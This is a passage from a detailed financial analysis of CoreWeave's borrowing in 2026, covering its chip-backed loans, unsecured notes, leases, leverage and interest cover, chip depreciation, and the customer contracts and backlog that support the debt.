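In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave disclosed a securities class action, filed in January against the company and some of its executives, and a derivative action, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf. In the report's risk section, CoreWeave cites both as examples of the lawsuits that often follow large swings in a share price, without linking either to the founders' sales. Neither 杨 nor Ehsan mentions an official inquiry into the sales.

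The sales could still come up in the class action. Shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them often cite share sales as evidence of a motive for keeping the price high. Rule 10b5-1 provides no defence against such a claim, but executives can use a plan's date to argue that they decided to sell before making the disputed statements.

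## How CoreWeave borrows

All of CoreWeave's lenders have a claim on its money ahead of the shareholders, including the founders, but some lenders are much better protected than others. Loans to its subsidiaries are secured by chips and a customer's payments. Notes from the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., are unsecured, and their holders depend heavily on what the subsidiaries have left over.

### Loans against chips and contracts

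At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had seven delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which its subsidiaries draw in stages as equipment arrives. The largest is the $8.5 billion DDTL 4.0, signed in March 2026. CoreWeave describes its terms in its first-quarter 2026 report.

The borrower is a subsidiary called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, or CCAC VIII, which exists to hold one set of chips and the customer contract that goes with them. CoreWeave has blacked out the customer's name in its filings, but press reports identify the customer as Meta.

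The lenders committed the whole $8.5 billion at the start, and CCAC VIII can draw it until the end of June 2027. The size of each draw depends on what the equipment cost and on how much cash the project should bring in compared with its loan payments. CCAC VIII pays 0.5% a year on whatever it hasn't drawn. At the end of March it had drawn $1.26 billion, so the fee on the rest came to about $36 million a year, far less than the interest it would owe if it borrowed that money while the chips were still on order.

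Once the chips are running, the customer's payments go to CCAC VIII, which must cover its loan payments before it can send any cash to its parent. It must also keep a reserve of about three months' interest, repayments and running costs. Monthly repayments begin by mid-2027, and the loan ends in March 2032.

About $4.5 billion of the loan has a floating interest rate, 2.25 percentage points above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). SOFR is a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The other $4 billion has a fixed rate, which the trade site Converge Digest puts at about 5.9%. CCAC VIII must hedge at least 95% of its floating-rate borrowing once the drawing period ends, so a later rise in SOFR should cost it little.

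If CCAC VIII defaults, its lenders can take nearly everything it owns or take over the subsidiary itself. The loan is non-recourse, which means the lenders cannot pursue the parent for any shortfall except in limited cases.

### The layers of debt

The balances in the table come from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of all seven loan agreements, and the other figures come from CoreWeave's filings and announcements. "Owed" means the balance on 30 September 2026. The other amounts for DDTLs are the full amounts lenders committed. A rate marked "about" is the company's own estimate including fees, except for the fixed rate on DDTL 4.0.

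| Debt | Size | Interest rate | Due | What backs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDTL 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 | $6.4 billion owed | about 9% to 15% | 2028 to 2031 | chips, contracts and parent guarantee |
| DDTL 3.0 (July 2025) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4 points | August 2030 | chips, OpenAI contract and partial parent guarantee |
| DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | chips and a contract, reportedly with Meta |
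| DDTL 5.0 (May 2026) | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5 points | November 2031 | chips, contracts and parent guarantee |
| DDTL 5.5 (August 2026) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5 points | September 2031 | chips, shorter contracts and parent guarantee |
| Bank credit line | $2.5 billion limit in March | about 6% | November 2029 | certain company assets |
| Vendor financing | $6.9 billion owed | about 10% | mostly by 2030 | parent is liable |
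| Notes sold in 2025 | $3.75 billion | about 10% | June 2030 and February 2031 | nothing pledged |
| Notes sold in April 2026 | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | 2031 | nothing pledged |
| Notes sold in June 2026 | $3.55 billion | 9.625% on those due 2032 | 2032 for the 9.625% notes | nothing pledged |
| Convertible notes sold in 2025 | $2.6 billion | about 2% | December 2031 | nothing pledged |
| Convertible notes sold in 2026 | $4.2 billion | 2.875% | 2033 | nothing pledged |

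Vendor financing is credit from the companies that sell CoreWeave its servers and software, which let it pay over several years.

CoreWeave sold the April notes in two batches a week apart, of $1.75 billion and $1 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), one of its law firms. The 9.625% notes were not among CoreWeave's debts at the end of March, so they were probably part of the $3.55 billion sale in June, which included the first euro junk bonds from a US AI infrastructure company (Scott, 2026).

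Cape Fear Advisors counts $14.5 billion of ordinary and convertible notes added in the first nine months of 2026, while the 2026 sales in the table total $10.5 billion. The finance chief said CoreWeave sold convertible notes in the second quarter, and these probably account for most of the $4 billion difference.

Convertible notes have low interest rates because holders can exchange them for shares, which is valuable if the share price rises far enough. At 2.875%, the $4.2 billion issue costs CoreWeave about $121 million a year in interest, compared with about $410 million at the 9.75% it paid on its April notes. In return for the lower interest, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company if the share price rises enough for holders to convert. Otherwise, CoreWeave has to repay the $4.2 billion in cash in 2033.

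CoreWeave has already settled one small debt in shares. It had issued $172 million of interest-free convertible notes to the former owners of a company it bought. In April 2026 it repaid the notes with about 1.6 million new shares, priced at $106.61 each.

### Why the parent borrows too

Loans to the subsidiaries rarely cover the full price of the chips. Under DDTL 5.5, lenders provide at most $70 of every $100 spent, and the parent has to provide the rest. The parent also pays the company's overheads and the interest on its own notes.

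As a result, most of the new debt in 2026 has been outside the subsidiaries. CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion, after repayments, in the first nine months of the year, and only $8 billion of that was in the chip-backed loans, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The borrowing against signed contracts that CoreWeave often emphasises therefore accounted for less than a third of the increase.

The mix of debt should shift somewhat toward the subsidiaries' loans, because at the end of September the subsidiaries could still draw about $5.3 billion on the three newest ones. CoreWeave also said in November that it would not sell more unsecured notes at current yields, as Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

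### How one company can have both investment-grade and junk debt

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely they think the borrower is to repay it. Moody's lowest investment-grade rating is Baa3, and investors call anything below that "junk". Many pension funds and insurers can buy little or no junk debt, so investment-grade debt has a much larger market.

Moody's rates DDTL 4.0 A3, three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, and DBRS rates it A (low), although CoreWeave itself has a junk rating. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026) describes the facility as the first investment-grade financing backed by high-performance computing equipment and a customer contract.

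The two ratings can differ because they cover different risks. DDTL 4.0's lenders have first claim on payments from a customer with strong credit, and they can take the chips if the payments stop. Holders of CoreWeave's own notes depend on the whole company's ability to pay its debts.

CoreWeave arranged its next loan, DDTL 5.0, only two months later. It also paid for Nvidia chips, but Moody's rated it Ba2, two steps below investment grade. Fitch reportedly rated it BB+, one step below, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *CoreWeave's $3.1B GPU Loan Gets Its Official Legal Close*. The only explanation in the filing is that the customers behind the loan are not investment grade, as Cape Fear Advisors notes in *The Price of the Seat*.

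DDTL 5.0 costs 2.25 percentage points more than DDTL 4.0, even though only DDTL 5.0 has a parent guarantee. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, takes this as evidence that another factor outweighs the guarantee. The loans also differ in size, lead banks and restrictions on the borrower, so differences between their customers may not explain the whole gap. The guarantee was probably never worth much, because the parent has a junk credit rating. If CoreWeave's customers stopped paying, the parent would probably be short of cash when its lenders needed the guarantee.

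Customers' credit also affects how much CoreWeave can borrow. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that under two of the company's agreements, lenders provide up to 90% against a contract with an investment-grade customer and 75% against any other. When customers have weaker credit, the parent therefore has to fund more itself, and the interest rate is higher.

Lenders still bear some risk from CoreWeave even when its customer has strong credit. Under the contracts CoreWeave has filed, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) stresses in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It*. Meta's credit does little to protect the lenders if a data centre opens a year late.

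### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

DDTL 5.5 is a riskier kind of loan because it runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average only three. Earlier loans generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The DDTL 5.5 lenders are therefore also betting that CoreWeave can rent out the same chips again when the contracts end.

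Repayments begin in February 2027, but the exact schedule is not public. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $2.6 billion and repaid it in equal monthly amounts, it would still owe nearly $1 billion at the end of 2029. Three-year contracts starting in late 2026 would expire at about the same time.

CoreWeave (2026) described the longer loan as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. The lenders had enough confidence to make the loan, but they charged one percentage point more than on DDTL 5.0 and financed at most 70% of the equipment.

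In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Nitin Agrawal attributed the loan's price partly to bad timing. He said the company had priced it in one of the worst weeks of the year for credit markets, and that its borrowing costs had since fallen. The market and the shorter contracts probably both contributed, but the price alone doesn't show how much each added.

On the same call, Agrawal said that a typical five-year contract fully repays the debt on its chips by the time the contract ends. This is an important part of the company's case for its business, but some of the DDTL 5.5 debt may remain after its contracts end. At $2.6 billion, DDTL 5.5 is a fairly small part of CoreWeave's borrowing, but it will matter more if CoreWeave takes out many more loans like it.

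Agrawal also said that CoreWeave's average cost of debt had fallen by almost three percentage points in a year. The average can fall even if each new loan costs more than the last similar one, because CoreWeave has been paying off old loans that cost 11% to 15% and adding convertible notes that cost under 3%.

CoreWeave's investment-grade loans have also become more expensive. In March, it paid 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark on DDTL 4.0. In December, it paid 3 points over the benchmark on a $4.35 billion loan backed by a Meta contract, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026).

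### Who gets paid first

The noteholders' main disadvantage is that they lent to the parent, while much of the company's earning power is in the subsidiaries. As their owner, the parent gets only what remains after the subsidiaries' creditors have been paid.

Suppose a company fails. It has two subsidiaries, A and B:

- A owes $70 million on a loan without a parent guarantee. Its chips and contract sell for $90 million.
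- B owes $60 million, and the parent guarantees the loan. Its chips and contract sell for $40 million.
- The parent owes $100 million on unsecured notes. It has $10 million of its own, after paying off its bank credit line.

A's lenders take their $70 million, and the other $20 million goes to the parent. B's lenders take B's $40 million, then use the guarantee to claim the $20 million they are still owed from the parent.

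The parent now has $30 million. It owes $120 million, made up of the notes and the guarantee claim. If those claims rank equally, everyone gets 25 cents on the dollar from the parent:

| In millions | Owed | Received from subsidiary | Received from parent | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's lenders | $70 | $70 | $0 | 100% |
| B's lenders | $60 | $40 | $5 | 75% |
| Noteholders | $100 | $0 | $25 | 25% |

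Shareholders get nothing. The guarantee makes things worse for the noteholders, who would have recovered 30% without it.

They are also very exposed to the price of the chips. If A's assets had sold for $70 million, its lenders would still have lost nothing, but the noteholders would have recovered only about 8%. At $60 million, A's lenders would have lost $10 million, with no right to claim it from the parent.

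Convertible noteholders would be in the same position as the other noteholders, because they would have no reason to exchange their notes for worthless shares. A real bankruptcy would also take longer and cost more. The lenders might prefer to keep the chips running, because a customer contract is worth little once the computers are off.

### The main restrictions on CoreWeave

The loan agreements contain covenants, promises that restrict what the borrower can do. DDTL 4.0 limits CCAC VIII's ability to take on other debt, pay dividends, sell assets or merge with another company. These rules keep its chips and cash available to its lenders. CCAC VIII must repay the loan early if it defaults or if the company has a change of control, as the agreement defines that term.

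There is also a "cash trap", which the blogger tscsw describes in *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. If CoreWeave breaches the customer contract badly enough to give the customer a right to cancel, CCAC VIII must keep all its cash. This applies even if the customer stays and CCAC VIII has made every loan payment on time. The parent could lose access to cash it needs for its own debts long before the subsidiary defaults. DDTL 3.0 also has a cash trap, which names OpenAI.

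Under DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, the cash that CoreWeave expects from the contracts must be at least 1.4 times the remaining loan payments. A subsidiary with $100 million of payments left would need $140 million in expected cash from its contracts. If the expected cash dropped to $126 million, the contracts could support only $90 million of payments, so the subsidiary would have to pay down roughly $10 million early. The loans also have a separate limit based on the declining value of the chips, and the subsidiary has to make whichever repayment is larger.

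Rules like these can make repayments uneven. CoreWeave repaid $1.85 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026, but only $394 million in the third quarter.

DDTL 2.1 also protects lenders if a customer renegotiates. Changing certain contracts cannot reduce the loan payments below the schedule set in September 2025 unless the lenders agree. If a customer negotiated a lower price, CoreWeave would have to make up the difference with other money.

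### When the debts fall due

CoreWeave repays its chip loans over their life, which suits equipment that loses value quickly. It repays ordinary notes all at once at the end. The repayment schedule in its first-quarter report covers debts at 31 March 2026. In the table, the split between notes and other debt comes from matching the schedule to the company's list of notes:

| Year due | Total | Ordinary and convertible notes | Other debt |
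| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to December 2026 | $6.07 billion | – | $6.07 billion |
| 2027 | $5.65 billion | – | $5.65 billion |
| 2028 | $3.80 billion | – | $3.80 billion |
| 2029 | $2.89 billion | – | $2.89 billion |
| 2030 | $2.35 billion | $2.00 billion | $0.35 billion |
| After 2030 | $4.39 billion | $4.34 billion | $0.05 billion |

The 2026 figure includes the small debt that CoreWeave settled in shares that April.

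Nearly half the debt was due by the end of 2027, and almost all the notes were due after the other debts. This helps noteholders in one way, because each chip loan that CoreWeave pays off leaves the chips that secured it free of debt. But noteholders have to wait longest for their money, and in the meantime CoreWeave can pledge new chips to new lenders.

Scheduled repayments have grown since then, especially for 2027. At the end of September, CoreWeave had $10.97 billion of principal due in 2027, up from $6.18 billion three months earlier. That is a large sum for a company that expects about $13 billion of revenue in 2026, although its revenue is growing quickly.

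Customer payments to the subsidiaries will cover some of the 2027 repayments. But Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal is outside the seven chip loans, depending on how quickly the subsidiaries repay. The parent would then have to repay roughly $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, before any interest on its notes.

### Data-centre leases

CoreWeave also owes rent on its data centres, and its debt total doesn't include that rent. Fortune reported that in November 2025 the company had $34 billion of scheduled payments on leases due to start between then and 2028. CoreWeave didn't borrow this money, but it has committed to paying it, much as it would a loan.

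Banks back some of the leases with letters of credit, which let a landlord collect from the bank if CoreWeave does not pay. CoreWeave had $314 million of these letters in March 2026, mainly for leases. They reduce the amount it can borrow on its bank credit line.

The leases can last much longer than the customer contracts, which run for about five years. One lease that began in April 2025 runs for 14 years, and some of the letters of credit extend to 2041. CoreWeave will have to keep finding new business for some of these buildings long after the current contracts end and the chips inside have been replaced.

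## What gross leverage of 6.3 times means

With gross leverage of 6.3 times, CoreWeave would owe 6.3 times its yearly EBITDA, before deducting its cash. It would need more than six years to repay that debt, even if all its EBITDA went to repayments and none to interest, tax or new chips. US bank regulators told lenders in 2013 that a ratio above six was a concern in most industries. George Schultze, an investor who specialises in troubled companies, called CoreWeave "'Exhibit One' for overleveraged balance sheets" in Burns (2026), *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. He added, however, that he was no expert on neoclouds.

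The Motley Fool reported the 6.3 figure on 17 October 2026 as a projection for the end of the year. It is unclear who made the projection, or which debt and EBITDA figures they used. CoreWeave's own results give some idea. It had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to Dina, so a ratio of 6.3 implies this much EBITDA:

$46.9 billion ÷ 6.3 = about $7.4 billion

In October, CoreWeave was still forecasting 2026 revenue of $12.4 billion to $13.2 billion. Adjusted EBITDA of $7.4 billion would be 58% of the middle of that range, close to the 61% of revenue that CoreWeave (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025, when adjusted EBITDA was $838 million. The projection therefore probably compares debt of $47 billion to $50 billion with adjusted EBITDA for the whole of 2026.

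### How much CoreWeave owes

Several totals for CoreWeave's debt were in circulation by November, and the largest was not the latest:

| Total | Date | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $35.6 billion | end of June 2026 | debt |
| about $52 billion | end of June 2026 | debt and leases |
| about $50 billion | unclear | unclear |
| $46.9 billion | end of September 2026 | debt |

The $35.6 billion figure comes from CoreWeave's second-quarter report, as cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). 董 gives the $52 billion total, which implies about $16.4 billion of leases. The $50 billion figure, from the financial data company LSEG, could include leases or be a later count of debt alone.

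The two June totals and the September total are therefore consistent. CoreWeave's debt grew by about $11 billion, or nearly a third, between June and September.

Simply Wall St (2026) gives a slightly lower debt figure for June, $35.1 billion, probably because balance sheets usually show debt after deducting issuance fees and discounts. If so, CoreWeave has to repay a little more than the $46.9 billion on its September balance sheet.

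Including leases raises the ratio. If CoreWeave still had $16.4 billion of leases in September, its debt and leases totaled $63.3 billion. Most of the rent has already been deducted from its EBITDA of $7.4 billion as a running cost, so adding it back avoids counting the leases twice. If rent is $2 billion a year, a rough guess for leases of this size, EBITDA before rent is $9.4 billion and the ratio is 6.7. Without that adjustment, the ratio is 8.5.

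The lease total will grow, because companies generally add a lease to the balance sheet only when it starts, and many of CoreWeave's had not started by late 2025. According to 董, CreditSights analyst Jordan Chalfin worries that customers would have little reason to renew their shorter contracts if the industry built too many data centres.

Simply Wall St puts CoreWeave's total liabilities at $72.0 billion in June, $20 billion more than its debt and leases combined. The difference includes unpaid bills and customers' advance payments. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, says customers have become the company's key lender. CoreWeave owes them computing time instead of cash, so the advances do not count towards gross leverage, and the company will look less indebted if it can persuade customers to pay more of their bills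 early.

### The debt comes before the revenue

Gross leverage exaggerates the debt burden of a fast-growing company, because new debt is counted immediately while the EBITDA it helps generate takes a year to be fully counted.

The invented company that borrowed $1 for chips earns 35 cents of EBITDA a year from them. If the chips start operating on 1 October, they earn less than 9 cents by the end of December, and the company's leverage is 11.4 times. A year later, with the same chips and customer and none of the debt repaid, its leverage is 2.9 times because it now has a full year of EBITDA.

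CoreWeave is always in this position, on a much larger scale. The chips it bought with the $11 billion it added in the third quarter could have contributed very little to that quarter's results. It expects annualized revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes, compared with a little over $13 billion for 2026 as a whole.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on which year of EBITDA goes into it. The estimates below all use the September debt of $46.9 billion and assume that adjusted EBITDA is 60% of revenue:

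| Revenue used | Revenue | EBITDA at 60% | Gross leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four quarters to September 2026 | about $9.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 7.9 times |
| CoreWeave's forecast for 2026 | $13.15 billion | $7.9 billion | 5.9 times |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $14.6 billion | $8.8 billion | 5.3 times |
| Yearly rate expected at the end of 2026 | $20.5 billion | $12.3 billion | 3.8 times |

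The 7.9 ratio best reflects what CoreWeave has actually earned. The 3.8 ratio is too low because it uses December's revenue but September's debt. If debt reached $55 billion by the end of the year, that ratio would be 4.5.

Margins might also improve. Freedom Capital Markets, which rates the shares a buy, expects adjusted EBITDA to reach nearly 69% of revenue by the end of the year, according to Benzinga's *CoreWeave's Controversial Debt Deal Could Boost Profits* (2026). That would lower the ratio from 3.8 to 3.3. But the lower ratios all depend on data centres opening on schedule, which some failed to do in 2025.

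Data websites can show much higher leverage ratios. opencapital.sh puts CoreWeave's net debt, which is debt minus cash, at 10.6 times EBITDA for the first quarter of 2026. Its other figures imply net debt of about $31.8 billion. CoreWeave had only about $25 billion of debt at the time, so the site must also count leases. Dividing $31.8 billion by 10.6 gives EBITDA of $3 billion, less than half the 2026 EBITDA implied by the 6.3 times ratio. The site uses EBITDA from a past year, when CoreWeave was much smaller.

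CoreWeave's leverage can be fairly compared with that of Nebius, another neocloud, or Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, only if the ratios treat leases the same way and cover the same period. Even then, equal ratios would not mean equal risk, because Oracle can use profits from its software to pay interest if its data centres earn less than expected, while CoreWeave and Nebius have much less to fall back on.

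Burns reports that Nebius has also borrowed a lot, selling $5.75 billion of convertible notes in August 2026, some paying 0.5% interest and the rest 4.5%. Morningstar gives CoreWeave, Oracle and other neoclouds its "Very High" uncertainty rating, but it rates Nvidia the same, so debt can't be the only reason for the rating.

### How long the chips last

EBITDA also makes CoreWeave look stronger than it is, because it excludes the cost of chips wearing out. A pipeline company can take many years to repay its debt because its pipes will still be carrying gas at the end, but CoreWeave expects its chips to last six years. At 6.3 times EBITDA, most of them would be worn out before the company could repay its debt, even if it paid no interest. The 2026 ratio exaggerates this problem because much of the company's EBITDA is still to come, though even a low ratio wouldn't guarantee that CoreWeave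 could repay its debt.

The invented company has leverage of 2.9 times after its first full year whether its chips last five years or three. But if they last only three, it collects 75 cents in rent after interest, which isn't enough to repay the dollar it borrowed.

When CoreWeave listed its shares, some analysts already thought it would be more honest to write off the chips over three years instead of six (Fortune, 2025). For $6 billion of chips, that would raise yearly depreciation from $1 billion to $2 billion, cutting profit by $1 billion a year but leaving EBITDA unchanged. Fortune also reported that CoreWeave's payments on some of its loans rise with depreciation, so a shorter write-off period could also cost the company cash.

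As a rough estimate, if adjusted EBITDA was 60% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it was about $2.2 billion. Dina quotes Intrator as saying that the adjusted operating margin, which is calculated after depreciation, had reached double digits. That means adjusted operating income was at least $366 million, so depreciation and amortisation would be at most about $1.8 billion.

Most of this charge is for chips and other computing equipment. Spreading the cost over five years instead of six would have added about a fifth, or up to $360 million for the quarter. CoreWeave's operating income was only $207 million, so it would probably have made an operating loss. Spreading it over three years could have made the loss around $1.6 billion.

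The best evidence that chips have a long useful life is the price customers pay to rent old ones. According to Fortune, Intrator said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. Chips that were nearly worthless after three years would not rent for that much. But computing power was scarce in 2026, and customers who couldn't get the newest chips had to take older ones. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, and they could lose value quickly if the shortage ended.

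CoreWeave's contracts last about five years, so it usually has to find another customer for a chip's sixth year. A sixth of the chip's original cost is still on the books at that point. If no one wants to rent the chip, CoreWeave will have to write off whatever it can't recover by selling it.

### Interest cover

Interest cover is operating income divided by interest. It includes depreciation as a cost, so it is a harder test than gross leverage for a company like CoreWeave. In the third quarter of 2026:

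$207 million ÷ $846 million = 0.24

CoreWeave's operating income was about a quarter of the interest it owed. That income is measured after depreciation, which uses no cash. EBITDA, which is measured before depreciation, was roughly $2.2 billion, or 2.6 times the interest, so CoreWeave was in no immediate danger of missing its interest payments. But money spent on interest cannot be used to replace chips, and a company with interest cover this low needs new loans to stay the same size, let alone grow.

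CoreWeave's interest cover is low but improving. In the second quarter, the company had adjusted operating income of $128 million and net interest expense of $640 million, according to Fortune, which gives interest cover of 0.20. On the same adjusted basis, cover more than doubled to at least 0.43 in the third quarter.

CoreWeave's forecasts suggest that interest cover will rise again in the fourth quarter but stay below one. It expects adjusted operating income of $1.275 billion to $1.375 billion for 2026. After the second and third quarters, that leaves roughly $0.9 billion at most for the fourth, when it expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion.

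At that rate, interest would cost $4.2 billion to $4.6 billion a year, or between a fifth and a quarter of the revenue CoreWeave expects to be earning by then. Operating income would have to be at least that share of revenue to cover the interest. In the third quarter, operating income was less than 6% of revenue, or a little over 10% on the adjusted measure.

An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) called the interest rate that neoclouds pay critical to the viability of their business model, and warned about increases of as little as one or two percentage points. One extra point on $46.9 billion of debt would cost CoreWeave about $470 million a year, though its interest costs would rise gradually because of fixed rates and hedges.

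### Do the chips earn more than the debt costs?

DA Davidson analyst Gil Luria argues that CoreWeave destroys value each time it borrows. 董 reports that Luria estimates the company pays about 9% on its debt and earns about 1% on what it invests. Even the company's target return of 4% to 5% would not cover the interest. Luria compares this to borrowing at 9% to buy US government bonds that pay 5%.

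His 9% is about right. CoreWeave's third-quarter interest comes to $3.4 billion over a full year, or 8.2% of its average debt during the quarter. 董 does not explain how Luria reached 1%, but a standard calculation, a year's operating income divided by the sum of debt, leases and shareholders' equity, gives nearly the same answer. Simply Wall St puts equity at $5.0 billion in June.

The table applies this calculation to three quarters of 2026. It assumes that leases and equity did not change between June and September, and that capital reaches $75 billion by the end of the year:

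| Quarter of 2026 | Adjusted operating income | Times four | Capital | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | $128 million | $0.5 billion | $57 billion | 0.9% |
| Third | at least $366 million | $1.5 billion | $68 billion | 2.1% |
| Fourth, from forecasts | at most $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion | $75 billion | 4.7% |

Luria's 1% is therefore a fair description of CoreWeave in mid-2026 but a poor guide to what its chips will earn over their lives, because it divides the income from chips already in use by the cost of all the chips, including those not yet installed. His comparison with government bonds has the same weakness, since a bond starts paying interest immediately.

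Timing explains only part of the gap. By the fourth quarter the return could be near the top of the 4% to 5% range, still only about half the cost of the debt. To earn 9% on $75 billion, CoreWeave would need operating income of $6.75 billion a year, a third of the revenue rate it expects at the end of 2026. If a fifth of the capital was in equipment not yet earning anything, it would need $5.4 billion from the rest, or about 26% of revenue, while its operating margin has so far only just passed 10%.

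All of these returns also assume that chips last six years. With five-year depreciation, the third-quarter return would be close to zero.

Several banks have made similar criticisms. On 21 September, Rothschild Redburn began covering CoreWeave and Nebius with sell ratings. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave and Nebius Just Got Sell Ratings* says the bank objected more to the business model than to the share price. On 20 October, HSBC kept its "reduce" rating on CoreWeave and cut its price target to $39, a dollar below the listing price. It argued that CoreWeave had deep structural disadvantages against other AI cloud providers, according to 中金在线's *CoreWeave(CRWV.US) 股价腰斩，汇丰(HSBC.US)看空指结构性劣势难改* (2026). Borrowing costs are one obvious disadvantage, since Amazon can make a profit at rental prices that would leave CoreWeave with a loss after interest.

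Goldman Sachs upgraded CoreWeave's shares on 19 October, arguing that the market was overestimating the company's future borrowing costs and underestimating the returns on its computing equipment, as Burns reports. The shares rose more than 7% during the day but closed 0.4% lower, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026).

Goldman has a good case on borrowing costs. CoreWeave's unsecured notes yielded nearly 16% that week, but the company borrows mostly through other debt. Its riskiest recent chip loan, the $2.6 billion DDTL 5.5, was trading at about 98 cents on the dollar, while the unsecured notes had dropped below 80 cents. Dina reports that the company was discussing a new investment-grade loan at 7% to 7.5% in November.

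But chip loans don't cover the full price of the chips, and CoreWeave must also pay to raise the rest. Morningstar analyst Luke Yang told Burns that CoreWeave took on so much debt because it was cheaper than equity over the long term. With bond yields this high, he said, selling shares or convertible notes becomes the natural choice. That would reduce the interest bill and improve gross leverage and interest cover without increasing what the chips earn, but existing shareholders would own less of the company.

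The third-quarter results gave some support to Goldman's view of returns. CoreWeave's adjusted operating margin reached double digits a quarter earlier than planned, and the company raised its forecast for the year. It also reported sharply rising prices, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Nach dem 25-Prozent-Sprung* (2026). Higher prices help most when CoreWeave signs new contracts or rents out old chips again, so their full effect should take several years to appear. HSBC remained sceptical after the results. On 12 November, after the shares had jumped 25%, the bank thought they could fall by about 20%.

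## The customer contracts and Nvidia ties behind the debt

CoreWeave's lenders rely mainly on its customer contracts, because its chips lose value every year and it has a junk credit rating. At the end of September 2026, its backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts already signed, was $132.5 billion, nearly three times its debt. But much of that revenue depends on computing capacity that CoreWeave hasn't switched on yet, and customers generally don't have to pay for capacity that isn't ready.

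### What customers must pay for

According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed under take-or-pay contracts. Under these contracts, customers owe the money whether or not they use the chips, but only once the chips are installed and working. The table shows the main terms Cape Fear Advisors found in CoreWeave's filed contracts with OpenAI and Meta and in the loans that depend on customer contracts. "Force majeure" means an event outside a company's control, such as a natural disaster.

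| Situation | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The customer needs less computing than it reserved | It still pays the full amount |
| Force majeure delays the service | OpenAI can cancel the order after 30 days and recover prepaid fees for services it hasn't received. Meta can also get a refund, after a period that CoreWeave has blacked out |
| CoreWeave breaches the contract badly enough to let the customer leave | The cash trap takes effect on at least four of the chip loans |
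| The customer breaches the contract | CoreWeave can set the customer's prepaid money against its losses |
| The contract runs out | The customer can leave or negotiate a new price |

Meta's filed contract with CoreWeave requires it to pay only for services it receives. SpaceX leases GPUs on stricter terms from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and reportedly has to keep paying even if the equipment fails. A similar commitment from Meta would make CoreWeave's lenders much safer.

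CoreWeave's customers have so far tolerated delays. Fortune reported that when a developer fell behind on a data centre in 2025, the customer accepted new dates and the contract kept its full value. Computing power was scarce, so a customer that left would have struggled to find it elsewhere. In a glut, the same customer could use a long delay to escape an expensive contract or demand a lower price.

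In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue, which is money received for work not yet done, "as contracts became cancellable". This means that some customers who had paid in advance could cancel, though they may not want to, particularly while prices are rising. CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds or terminated contracts.

Lenders charge for the risk that CoreWeave won't deliver. The Meta-backed loan that CoreWeave was discussing in November would cost 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points more than Meta's own five-year notes, which paid 5.85%. This fairly small difference suggests that the lenders expected CoreWeave to deliver, or thought the chips and the loan's other protections would cover most of their losses if it didn't.

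### How CoreWeave counts its backlog

Most companies with long contracts report their "remaining performance obligations", an accounting measure of the revenue they have yet to earn from signed contracts. CoreWeave's backlog adds other amounts that the company estimates it will earn, so the total depends partly on its own judgement.

It has grown very quickly:

| Date | Backlog |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $15 billion |
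| June 2025 | $30 billion |
| September 2025 | $55.6 billion |
| December 2025 | $66.8 billion |
| June 2026 | about $104 billion |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion |

The backlog falls as CoreWeave earns the revenue and rises as it signs new contracts. It rose by $28.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though CoreWeave earned $3.7 billion of revenue, so new contracts must have added about $32 billion. Most of this came early in the quarter, since CoreWeave (2026) had already announced $25 billion of additions when it published its second-quarter results on 11 August.

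The backlog equals nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $14.6 billion a year. CoreWeave's contracts last about five years on average, so the capacity already producing revenue could account for roughly $73 billion of the backlog at most. The other $60 billion or so, nearly half the total, has to come from capacity that was not yet producing revenue.

Comparing CoreWeave's whole backlog with its current debt is misleading. If the company keeps 60% of its revenue as EBITDA, $132.5 billion of revenue would produce about $80 billion. That is well above its September debt, but CoreWeave would also have to pay years of interest and buy chips for the contracts it has yet to start serving.

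### How much depends on AI laboratories

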